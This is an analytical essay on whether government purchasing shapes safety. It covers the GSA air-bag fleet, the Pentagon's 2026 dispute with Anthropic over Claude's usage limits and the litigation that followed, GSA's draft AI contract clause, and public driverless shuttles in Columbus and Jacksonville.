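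| Fleet | Vehicles | Estimated miles | Crashes in which air bags deployed | Drivers or front passengers with moderate or serious injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Tempos | 6,800 | 250 million | 126 | 13 |
| State police cars | 539 | 65 million | 41 | 3 |
| Total | 7,339 | 315 million | 167 | 16 |

Nobody in the 167 crashes had a known injury worse than "serious", the third of six levels on the scale NHTSA used. Roberts knew of no case of an air bag failing to deploy as designed. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 mph. The crash destroyed the car's electrical system before the sensors could trigger the air bag, but NHTSA judged that an air bag could not have saved the driver.

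Two air bags went off without a crash, both in parked, empty cars. One was a police car in which a dashboard light had warned of an electrical fault, but nobody had acted on it. The manufacturers changed both designs. A laboratory might not have found either fault, so this is a good example of a government learning by operating a system.

The record of no air bag failures in 167 crashes that should have triggered them is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if air bags failed in 1.8% of such crashes, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 167. NHTSA also had incomplete information about crashes in which air bags did not deploy, and any failures would be among those crashes.

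The fleet was far too small for anyone to measure lives saved, as GAO had predicted. The United States had 4.1 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1973 and 1.1 in 2019. At rates between those, 315 million miles of driving would result in between 3 and 13 deaths, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Even if a device prevented a third of driver deaths, the effect might not be clear in numbers that small.

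The fleet also did not reveal the most serious problem with early air bags: they sometimes killed people. GAO had warned in 1979 that an inflating air bag might endanger someone sitting out of position. By late 1996, a safety group petitioning NHTSA had counted 53 known air bag deaths and attributed 19 of them partly to air bags that inflated at low speeds, according to the Federal Register (1997). The government's cars had air bags only on the driver's side, and their drivers were mostly adults at work, so the fleet could reveal almost nothing about the danger to a child in the passenger seat. Deaths later became very rare, with a single confirmed case in 2008, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010).

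### Could 5,000 cars change the market?

GSA's order was tiny compared with the car market. GAO counted about 9.5 million cars sold in the United States for the 1974 model year, so an order for 5,000 would have been about one car in every 1,900. Automotive Fleet's *Uncle Sam's Fleet Expanding* (1977) reported that the government owned 88,113 sedans, so even an order to replace them all at once would have been under 1% of a year's sales. In an earlier column, Nader himself had doubted that Mercedes, which sold about 50,000 cars a year in the United States, could persuade other companies to adopt air bags by fitting them to all its US cars.

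If the purchase had an influence, it was probably because Ford had to design the system, test it and build it on a production line. Ford then offered air bags as an option on the Tempo and the similar Topaz. Insurers including Allstate and State Farm bought Tempos for their employees. In February 1988 Chrysler announced it would make driver air bags standard on six models. According to Nader, GSA had started a "competitive spiral".

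Nader is an interested witness, because he had lobbied for the purchase. Some of the facts he reports also fit his story badly. Mercedes had already made air bags standard without GSA's help, and General Motors had sold some cars with them in the 1970s. Chrysler, which hadn't bid for GSA's order, was the first of the three big American carmakers to make them standard on any model.

A federal rule better explains much of the change. In July 1984, about seven months before the Tempos were delivered, the Department of Transportation again required automatic protection, unless enough states passed laws making people wear seat belts. The department argued in the Federal Register (1984) that such laws, if properly enforced, would bring the greatest safety benefits most quickly. According to Nader, the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable laws, but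 several states deliberately passed laws that didn't qualify, so the requirement survived.

A company planning its models for the end of the decade therefore had to account for a rule that covered millions of cars. The rule probably created most of the demand for automatic protection, but companies could meet it with automatic belts, so it doesn't by itself explain why Chrysler chose air bags. Competition probably helped, as did a New York law that made insurers charge less for cars with air bags. The GSA order may also have made air bags more credible by showing that an American company could put them in an inexpensive car and that they worked.

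### Buying AI the same way

The Roberts Act suggests that a purchase specification can have the most influence when lawmakers suddenly want binding rules. If Congress gave NHTSA five months to write standards for driverless shuttles, its staff would look for requirements that suppliers already met, and the safety terms in government AI contracts would be an obvious place to start. A badly drafted clause in those contracts could then become a rule for every manufacturer.

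Governments also make up a larger share of the market for some kinds of AI than they did for cars. Few private companies need a system for detecting benefit fraud, and transit agencies are probably a large part of the market for slow shuttles on fixed routes. Suppliers of these systems can't easily ignore the government the way Ford, GM and Chrysler apparently did in 1968. But if hardly anyone else buys a product, the government's standards for it protect few other customers.

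It was relatively easy to see whether an air bag had worked. It either inflated or didn't, usually in a crash that someone reported, and a doctor could grade the injuries on a common scale. But when a scoring system wrongly flags someone for fraud, the person may give up the claim, and the agency may count the case as a success. An automated shuttle's collisions are easy to count, but if it fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back in time, nobody may notice. An agency that wanted to repeat the air-bag programme with AI would first have to decide what counts as a failure, and then pay people to look for failures that nobody reports.

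Safety features may also spread less readily to other customers from government purchases of AI than from government purchases of cars. Once Ford had designed an air bag for the Tempo and set up a production line, it had good reason to sell the same equipment to the public. A software company, however, can add a log of hard stops for one city and switch it off for the next customer at almost no cost.

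## Can the government as customer raise or lower AI safety limits?

Whether a term in a government AI contract changes anything outside the government depends on what the term covers and how much a supplier would lose by refusing it.

### How a contract term spreads

Suppose a company has 400 shuttles in service, and the cities that run 50 of them require a log of hard stops. Storing the data costs $200 a year per shuttle, so adding the log to the other 350 would cost $70,000 a year. If maintaining a second version of the software without the log would cost $100,000 a year in extra testing, the company will put the log in every shuttle. If a setting can turn the log off for $5,000 a year, only the cities' shuttles will have it.

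The same calculation applies when a large customer wants a limit removed. Anthropic has supplied national security users with Claude Gov, a separate version of its Claude AI models, since March 2025. Its usage policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Because a usage policy is only text, Anthropic could loosen it for one customer without changing it for the rest.

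Training is harder to vary in this way because a second large model is expensive to build. A contract term about how a model should be trained is therefore more likely to affect ordinary customers than one about what a particular buyer may do with it.

Terms also spread because lawyers copy them. A city that has never bought a chatbot will probably start from another government's contract. A main contractor may also have to pass its terms on to its suppliers. A clause that GSA proposed in June 2026 would impose some duties on AI developers that had signed no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A developer that refused might lose both the government and every contractor that sells to it as customers.

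### Contracts that ask for more

In April 2025, OMB's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at a reasonable cost. His memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers the whole contract, from identifying risks beforehand to closeout. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists directives on monitoring performance, intellectual property and avoiding dependence on one vendor.

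The memorandum applies to purchases that agencies have advertised since about October 2025. Contracts must let the agency regularly check a system's performance and risks, and must bar the vendor from using non-public government data to train its commercial models without the agency's consent. Agencies should also ask for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Such notice would help a city whose shuttle software changes overnight.

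For high-impact AI, the contract also has to support the agency's own duties under M-25-21, the companion memorandum on using AI. An agency can hardly assess a benefit-scoring model if the vendor withholds its test results. Agencies must pause or stop a high-impact use that does not comply, as the National Law Review notes, so if a vendor refuses to provide evidence, its customer might no longer be allowed to use the product.

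M-25-22 directs agencies to monitor performance but sets no minimum standard for it. One agency could buy a fraud model that wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants, another could accept 10%, and both could comply with the memorandum. The memorandum would raise the general standard only if many agencies set similar requirements.

Local governments have tried to do this together. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José, California, started in 2023, publishes templates that any public agency can use. They include a standard agreement with AI vendors and a fact sheet on which the vendor describes what its system does, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and where it is likely to fail. The fact sheet gives a small city questions it might not have known to ask, and a vendor that has completed it once can send it to the next city with almost no extra work.

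The fact sheet is easy to spread, but a vendor can fill it in truthfully without improving its product. It is much less clear whether any vendor has changed a product because of the templates. The best evidence would be a fault that a vendor found while answering the questions and then fixed for all its customers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest test of the government's power as an AI customer concerned limits that Anthropic wanted to keep on the use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of AI to kill without human control.

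That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits in emails and statements in the court record. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He was concerned about surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and partly because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He said the proposals were based on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and offered to help the Pentagon switch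 to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

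Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on March 3.

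Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that its terms constrained the military beyond what the law required, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He also objected to an "approval role" for the company. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

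I think that phone call is the strongest part of the government's case. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander can't plan an operation that depends on a company answering the phone and agreeing.

The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off was much weaker. The company provided unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems. It also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The government's lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future update, although the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

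### What refusal cost, and what others accepted

In 1968, when three big carmakers apparently declined to bid on its sedan contract, GSA considered buying smaller cars. The government's response to Anthropic went far beyond finding another supplier. The Treasury, the State Department, GSA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all cut off Claude within days. The dispute was about military contracts, but on February 28 it led the commission, a civilian safety regulator, to deny a request to authorise a Claude model.

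Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the $200 million its Pentagon agreement might have brought in over two years. A company deciding whether to refuse a Pentagon contract term would now also have to consider its sales to defense contractors, and perhaps to the rest of the government.

Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, with the company's own safety software as a further check. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits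 than to a supplier deciding how they applied.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. In April, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities, and news reports cited in the court's order said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. A supplier can evidently refuse a term and keep the government as a customer if the government badly needs its product, but a smaller company with an ordinary product probably couldn't.

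### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalties. She issued a permanent injunction against the measures.

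Her ruling left the Pentagon's power as a customer intact, since she wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It can require vendors to allow any lawful use and buy from those that agree. On her reading, it can't use the state's other powers to punish a company for refusing and publicly explaining why.

Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On September 25 that court voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion. The majority held that the law does not require bad intent, so Anthropic could be a risk because of "what Anthropic does, not why", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing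 that Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA warns that openly agreed licence terms could now count as a security risk.

The ruling could also extend the effects of the Pentagon's decision to companies outside the dispute. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it simpler to remove Claude everywhere than to prove that none of its Pentagon work uses it, which is the same one-product calculation as in the shuttle example.

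On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, despite Judge Lin's ruling on the other law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

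### GSA's draft clause

While the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, GSA proposed similar wording for civilian purchases. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have overridden suppliers' policies wherever the two conflicted, but it would also have given agencies more oversight of the systems they buy.

| Term in the first draft | Likely effect |
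| --- | --- |
| The government may use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" | Removes suppliers' own limits on lawful uses |
| The system must not refuse a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies | Removes some safeguards, though suppliers need not retrain the model |
| The system must summarise its intermediate steps and cite its sources | Helps staff trace and correct an answer |
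| The supplier must report security incidents within 72 hours | Gives faster warning of breaches, but not of wrong answers |
| The supplier must give notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakens safety guardrails | Helps agencies notice when a system becomes riskier |
| The government may run its own automated tests at any time | Allows independent checks, if the agency has staff to run them |

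The ban on refusals would have been hard to apply. A model usually refuses a request because its developer trained it to, in line with the developer's policies. If only retraining could remove the refusal, the draft seemed both to forbid the refusal and to excuse the supplier from removing it.

Some terms could also have kept safety improvements from reaching other buyers. The government would have had exclusive use of anything a supplier developed specifically for it under the contract. If an agency paid for a better way to detect false fraud accusations, the supplier would have needed written permission to offer it to a city or a bank. Ford needed no such permission when it began selling Tempos with air bags to the public. The government's tests would have counted as its own data, which it would have had no duty to disclose, so another buyer might have had to start testing from scratch.

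GSA planned to add the clause to the standing contracts through which agencies buy common products. It then postponed this and extended the comment period to April 3 at the industry's request, according to the law-firm alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. In its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concern" about changes including the irrevocable licence.

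The June redraft narrowed that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American language models, and added protection for trade secrets. Contractors welcomed the narrower licence but still had objections. The Professional Services Council, a trade group, told GSA in August that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could not realistically meet duties passed down from a contract they had never signed (summarised in PSC, 2026).

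The redraft was a non-binding request for comments. At the time of the notice, GSA had not decided whether to adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or as a deviation, a quicker departure from the standard purchasing rules. Still, outsiders saw the text and GSA changed it, whereas Hegseth's "any lawful use" order went straight to the Pentagon's contract officials.

### "Unbiased" models

The first draft also carried out a December 2025 OMB memorandum telling agencies to require "unbiased" language models. The memorandum followed an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. It sets two principles. The first, as GSA's draft words it, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to favor "ideological dogmas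 such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

An agency can roughly test the first principle by asking questions with known answers. The second is harder to test because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. It also looks less neutral itself because it names one side's ideas as the example of dogma. A defender could reply that taxpayers shouldn't fund a chatbot that lectures them, whichever party it agrees with.

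Suppliers had particular reason to worry about these principles because, under GSA's first draft, a supplier that lost its contract for violating them would have had to pay the reasonable cost of removing its system. The draft did not impose this charge for failing to report a security breach or allow human oversight. The redraft capped the charge and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination.

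I expect this term to affect ordinary users more than any other in the draft. It covers how the supplier develops the model as well as what the agency does with it. A supplier might satisfy it by adding special instructions to the government version, which would change nothing for anyone else. But if that didn't work and the supplier retrained its main model, other users, including students and foreign ministries, would get the revised answers too.

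### Who should set the limits?

On the second view of the dual role, the Pentagon acted as an operator with a stake in the outcome. It wanted to use Claude without restrictions, and it also decided that the restrictions were a security risk. Because the Pentagon writes its own policies for national security systems, Anthropic's usage policy was one of the few limits on its use of Claude that it could not change on its own.

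The decision also doesn't look much like one a safety regulator would make. A regulator that doubted Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons could have tested Claude on the task and published what results it safely could. The Michael memorandum contains no such test. When Hegseth met with Anthropic, he did not tell the company that its models were unsafe. Officials had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the same two limits were in force.

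But an operator can want fewer limits without wanting less safety. Soldiers may die if a system refuses an order during a battle, so an operator can have a good reason to insist that it obey. Hegseth's order also applied to every AI supplier, as a neutral rule would. Judge Lin's main finding concerned retaliation against a critic. A government that had never used AI could have that motive, so her ruling is only indirect evidence that operating the system biased the Pentagon's judgment.

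The government replies that voters elect the president and Congress, not Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

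This reply is more convincing for surveillance than for autonomous weapons. If surveillance law is out of date, what should replace it is a political question, and a company's contract is a poor substitute for an act of Congress. Whether Claude can reliably distinguish a soldier from a farmer is mostly a technical question, and its developer may know the answer before the buyer does. Elected officials can still overrule the developer, but that wouldn't make the model more reliable.

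The reply also works better when elected officials have made the decision. "Any lawful use" leaves everything Congress has not yet considered to the department that runs the system. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A separate bipartisan bill would require the Pentagon to set new reporting rules for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If enacted, a limit like Kelly's would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and neither Hegseth nor Amodei could negotiate it away.

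## Do public driverless shuttles teach regulators anything?

Columbus, Ohio, and Jacksonville, Florida, have both run public driverless shuttles with some federal money. When a passenger fell from her seat in Columbus, a federal regulator responded within five days, taking action in ten states. Jacksonville's service has run for longer and cost far more, but there is little public sign that any safety regulator has learned from it.

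### A hard stop at 7 miles an hour

In February 2020 the city's transport technology programme, Smart Columbus, began running two shuttles in Linden, a residential neighborhood, to take people to a community center and a rapid bus line. EasyMile, a French company, supplied the vehicles, and EmpowerBus, a local firm, provided ten attendants. The shuttles cost just over $1.1 million, paid for from a $50 million U.S. Department of Transportation grant (Smart Cities Dive, 2020). The city ran 115 tests and planning exercises before opening the line (Smart Columbus, *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles*, 2024).

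On February 20, one of the shuttles pulled away from a stop with an attendant and two passengers aboard, reached 7.1 mph and braked hard. A 44-year-old woman fell to the floor and went to hospital with minor injuries. *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* (Duncan, 2020) describes video from the shuttle's own cameras in which the braking also throws the attendant off his feet while he is talking. A rule that requires an attendant should probably also require the attendant to be seated.

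Smart Columbus took both shuttles out of service. On February 25 NHTSA told EasyMile to stop carrying passengers in 16 shuttles in ten states, writing that to continue "may present an unacceptable safety risk". The shuttles could still drive empty, which EasyMile took as a sign that NHTSA considered them safe for other road users, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The head of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought the order might well be right. But it came on the day of a hearing at which NHTSA faced criticism over its oversight of Tesla, and he said it smacked of "a PR stunt".

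EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, which Smart Columbus compares to the steering wheel slipping in a car. The software stops the shuttle if any of a set of conditions, called the safety chain, fails while the vehicle is moving. Uneven weight or a rough road can be enough to trigger a stop. There was no obstacle, and the software worked as EasyMile had designed it to.

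EasyMile then changed the conditions so that the shuttles would stop suddenly less often, staying within what Smart Columbus calls established safety limits. A shuttle that tolerates more deviation in its steering throws fewer people to the floor, but it might react later when the steering fails. Neither the city nor its passengers could easily judge how much deviation to allow.

### Seat belts, but no general rule

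NHTSA approved a return to service in May 2020. Fox Business' *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people* reports that the agency considered EasyMile's six proposed corrective actions sufficient. These included the software update and seat belts. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Lets Self-Driving Shuttle Resume Carrying People* adds that passengers could no longer stand and that attendants got more training in passenger safety and emergencies. Smart Columbus also lists an audio warning, more signs and another manual remote control for the attendant.

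The shuttles got seat belts only after NHTSA had stopped every EasyMile passenger service in the country. In July 2019, seven months before the fall in Columbus, a 76-year-old passenger in Utah needed medical help after another EasyMile shuttle stopped abruptly. Utah lowered the shuttle's top speed and the company put up warning signs. Those measures would have done little for the woman who fell in Columbus, because her shuttle was moving at about jogging speed, the city already had signs, and attendants already told people to hold on.

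An automated shuttle can brake for a steering reading, an insect or another vehicle's exhaust, so passengers have no chance to brace. City buses generally manage without seat belts, and EasyMile pointed out that subways and trams sometimes brake more abruptly than its shuttle did, but a bus driver usually brakes for something the passengers can also see. A regulator could hardly have learned about this unpredictable braking from the design documents, and I think it is the best example in this section of a public service teaching regulators something.

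NHTSA used that knowledge through permits. A shuttle without a steering wheel or brake pedals doesn't meet the federal vehicle standards, so it can operate only with NHTSA's permission, and NHTSA can attach conditions. It planned to review a corrective plan from each importer that held a permit. Such conditions are narrow. A later permission for Zoox, a robotaxi company, applied only to the vehicles listed in an appendix. A company that automates an ordinary van with a steering wheel may not need permission, in which case the conditions wouldn't apply to it.

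EasyMile's *Low Speed Emergency Stop for Safety Triggers Partial US Suspension* describes the company's safety plan as containing guidelines for all automated shuttles imported into the United States. Even by that description, the plan did not cover shuttles built domestically.

No general rule on sudden stops seems to have followed the fall. The fall probably did not prompt NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Automated Driving Systems* (2020), a proposal to change the vehicle standards. The agency's acting head signed it on March 16, less than four weeks after the fall, and agencies usually take many months to draft such a proposal. Even today the company would probably not have to report the fall under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, because the shuttle hit nothing.

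Several groups did learn from the fall. EasyMile learned that its steering limit was too tight for a Columbus street. Ten other organisations that ran its shuttles contributed to the new safety plan, so operators shared the lesson. The Linden attendant had restarted his shuttle after the fall to clear the road, while a passenger swore at him. Smart Columbus set up an independent panel, which recommended, among other things, that attendants avoid moving a shuttle after an incident unless a supervisor or the police tell them to.

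Some of this experience soon disappeared when EmpowerBus, whose attendants had ridden the shuttles every day, went out of business during the pandemic. The city had to look for a new operator.

The case only partly supports the idea that a government regulates better because it runs the system. Columbus ran the shuttles and NHTSA regulated them, and NHTSA could have learned the same thing from a fall on a university's shuttle. NHTSA's power to ground the vehicles mattered most. Columbus also didn't behave as the second view predicts. It stopped the service before anyone ordered it to, and NHTSA acted even though its own department had given Columbus a grant.

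### Fourteen vans in Jacksonville

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority (JTA), an independent state agency, opened its driverless line, Neighborhood Autonomous Vehicle Innovation (NAVI), on June 30, 2025. Fourteen electric Ford vans serve 12 stops on a 3.5-mile downtown route on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. NAVI cost $65 million to set up, including $39.5 million in local money, according to Kea Wilson's *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?* (2026).

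An attendant sits in the driver's seat of each van and takes over when necessary. JTA planned to keep attendants aboard for the first year, according to Jacksonville Today's *Driverless Downtown shuttles are drawing few riders* (2025). They were still aboard in October 2026.

As a customer, JTA set more than 200 requirements for the vans and put them through 81 tests and 35 scenarios before approving them, according to its *U2C NAVI Case Study*. It also helped create a statewide contract that other Florida agencies can use to buy automated vehicles. A regulator could copy JTA's tests, as with GSA's list of car-safety requirements in the 1960s, regardless of what anyone has learned from the service itself.

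For NAVI's first anniversary, JTA (2026) announced that the service had carried more than 15,200 passengers and that its vans had driven themselves for over 61,000 miles "without a safety incident caused by the autonomous driving system". JTA's chief executive, Nat Ford, said that Jacksonville's lessons were helping to define how public transport could adopt the technology safely.

### What the state transport department found

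JTA's *NAVI* web page calls the service "the first fully autonomous public transportation system network in the United States" and says that all 14 vehicles have an attendant.

According to Action News Jax's *‘Nightmare’*, an internal report by Florida's transport department found that the vans could not change lanes, had difficulty pulling into and out of stops, and sometimes braked hard because they misread conditions. The department pays for part of the service.

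Action News Jax, a local television station, takes "fully autonomous" to mean Level 5, a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere. That reading is strict, since most people would probably call Waymo's robotaxis fully autonomous even though they are Level 4 and drive themselves only under certain conditions. But calling NAVI fully autonomous is misleading on any ordinary reading if a van has trouble pulling into and out of stops, which a bus must do all day, and presumably needs its attendant whenever a parked truck blocks the lane. JTA could accurately have called NAVI an automated system that it was still testing with human supervision.

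The department's list contains the kind of knowledge that the first view expects public operation to produce. It also includes the problem seen in Columbus, this time with a different vehicle and different software. A federal rule requiring every operator to log hard stops would have let NHTSA compare the two cases. Instead, the department recorded the problem as a funder, and the public learned of it because a reporter obtained the document. Florida's transport department doesn't write vehicle safety standards, and nothing public shows that NHTSA used the findings.

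The department also didn't use them to cut off the money. In April 2026, JTA had as much as $6 million of state money at stake, along with perhaps $12.5 million from a 2018 federal grant that depended on it finding other support. The department said it would keep paying under its agreement, which did not require any particular level of autonomy. JTA could therefore have put up to $18.5 million at risk by admitting that the vans weren't ready. That is much more than Columbus had at stake, though it doesn't show that JTA misled anyone to protect the money.

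### Who was riding?

In August 2025 JTA staff received an email asking them to sign up and ride because "we are in dire need of riders". More than 50 employees, consultants and interns signed up for two-and-a-half-hour shifts, according to Action News Jax's *JTA employees paid to ride NAVI shuttle, inflating ridership on taxpayers’ dime*. They filled more than 330 shifts over 50 days of service. If each shift counted as one rider, staff made up almost 7% of reported ridership.

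JTA denied ever recruiting employees to boost ridership. It said that a limited number served as "ambassadors", who helped passengers get used to the service and collected their feedback. That is reasonable with a new kind of vehicle, and feedback from staff could even be useful to a regulator. But the reason given in the email was different, and JTA told city council members that it had included these employees in its daily passenger count.

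The staff rides make little difference to the cost per rider, while the choice of month matters much more. Florida's transport department put the running cost at about $1 million a month, and dividing that by each published ridership figure gives very different costs per rider.

| Ridership figure | Riders a month | Running cost per rider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First three months, as reported in October 2025 | 2,284 | $440 |
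| August 2025, the busiest month in JTA's later figures | 1,924 | $520 |
| Average over the first year | 1,267 | $790 |
| The state transport department's figure | 973 | $1,030 |
| November 2025, when a ride cost $1.75 | 819 | $1,220 |
| December 2025 | 447 | $2,240 |
| JTA's target for 2035, on weekdays only | About 5,900 | $170 |

These costs don't include the $65 million spent setting up the service. Leaving out the 330 staff rides would raise the first-year average by less than $20.

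The top row doesn't fit the others. Jacksonville Today reported 6,853 riders in the first three months. But in the monthly figures that Action News Jax later obtained, the best month had 1,924 riders, so no three months could total more than 5,772. Either one of the counts is wrong or they measure different things. The monthly figures agree with JTA's total for the year.

Fares explain some of the swings in ridership. NAVI was free until October 2025. Lister (2026) reports in *JTA fare cuts came amid budget shortfall, lower NAVI ridership* that it lost more than half its monthly riders between September and November. JTA made it free again in mid-December. Ridership recovered to 1,385 in February, then fell to 1,075 in March, or about 49 people a day, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Year-over-year ridership down through two months of JTA fare pilot*.

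If an agency's published passenger numbers need this much checking, a safety regulator should also want to see the raw records behind the agency's safety numbers, though it may not care about ridership itself.

### A factory and a request to NHTSA

JTA has another reason to want driverless shuttles to succeed. It plans to replace the Ford vans with purpose-built shuttles from HOLON, and it helped attract HOLON's first American factory to Jacksonville. HOLON is to invest $200 million there, and up to 100 of its shuttles could run downtown, according to Sustainable Bus' *Jacksonville's autonomous bus project NAVI completes first year*. JTA has already pre-ordered 100. A strict federal rule that delayed these vehicles would hurt a local employer as well as the shuttle service.

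Action News Jax reported that the HOLON shuttles were not yet legal on public streets because they lacked some required safety features. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which JTA says takes about a year and covers at most 2,500 vehicles annually. In its case study, JTA asks for a faster process for public transport, a higher limit (for example, 10,000 vehicles a year), and temporary flexibility for urgent needs such as a driver shortage.

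This is very direct evidence for the second view, because a public operator with vehicles on order is asking the safety regulator to make exemptions easier. The higher limit would not help JTA with its order, which would use only 4% of the existing limit for a single year. It would mainly help manufacturers. JTA also advises other agencies to "use your pioneering position to shape evolving regulations and industry standards".

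However, JTA is also asking for rules that don't exist yet, so it doesn't only want to avoid regulation. It complains that the federal government has no standard or approval process for automated-driving software, which leaves testing to a patchwork of state and local rules. It wants regulators and industry to agree on common tests.

Some of JTA's complaints come from experience and deserve an answer. The federal bus-testing programme drives vehicles through potholes to test their durability, but an automated shuttle is supposed to steer around them. JTA thinks the test should change. I'm less sure, since the software might not recognise a pothole full of rainwater, and vans that can't change lanes can't steer around very much. But whoever decides ought to hear from someone who has put such a vehicle through the process.

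### The software company leaves

The software company Oxa supplied the system that drove the vans. A few months after the launch, JTA learned that Oxa was leaving the passenger transport business and would stop its service at the end of the year, according to Action News Jax's *Software issue could put the brakes on self-driving function of NAVI shuttles*. Ford told a city council committee that the main contractor, Balfour Beatty, had to find a replacement. Balfour Beatty replied that maintaining the software was the vehicle operator's job, and said it understood that JTA had found a solution and that the service would continue.

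JTA had bought five years of service, but the subcontractor that supplied the vans' self-driving system wanted to leave within months. This is an extreme case of contractors keeping the knowledge. If another company's software had replaced the subcontractor's, much of what JTA had learned about when and why the vans brake would have been out of date.

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority (JTA) is suspending NAVI, its driverless shuttle service, because of budget problems. JTA overspent its budget by about $19 million in the year to September 2025, and the city council's auditor attributed $7 million of the overruns to running NAVI. A year later, JTA faced a shortfall of about $39 million, laid off nearly 200 people and announced that it would suspend both NAVI and the Skyway, its downtown monorail. NAVI's pause begins on January 1, 2027, when the vans' software expires, and should save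 about $487,000 a month, according to a News4JAX report quoted in a local forum thread, *Let’s Get Back to the Basics at JTA* (thelakelander, 2026).

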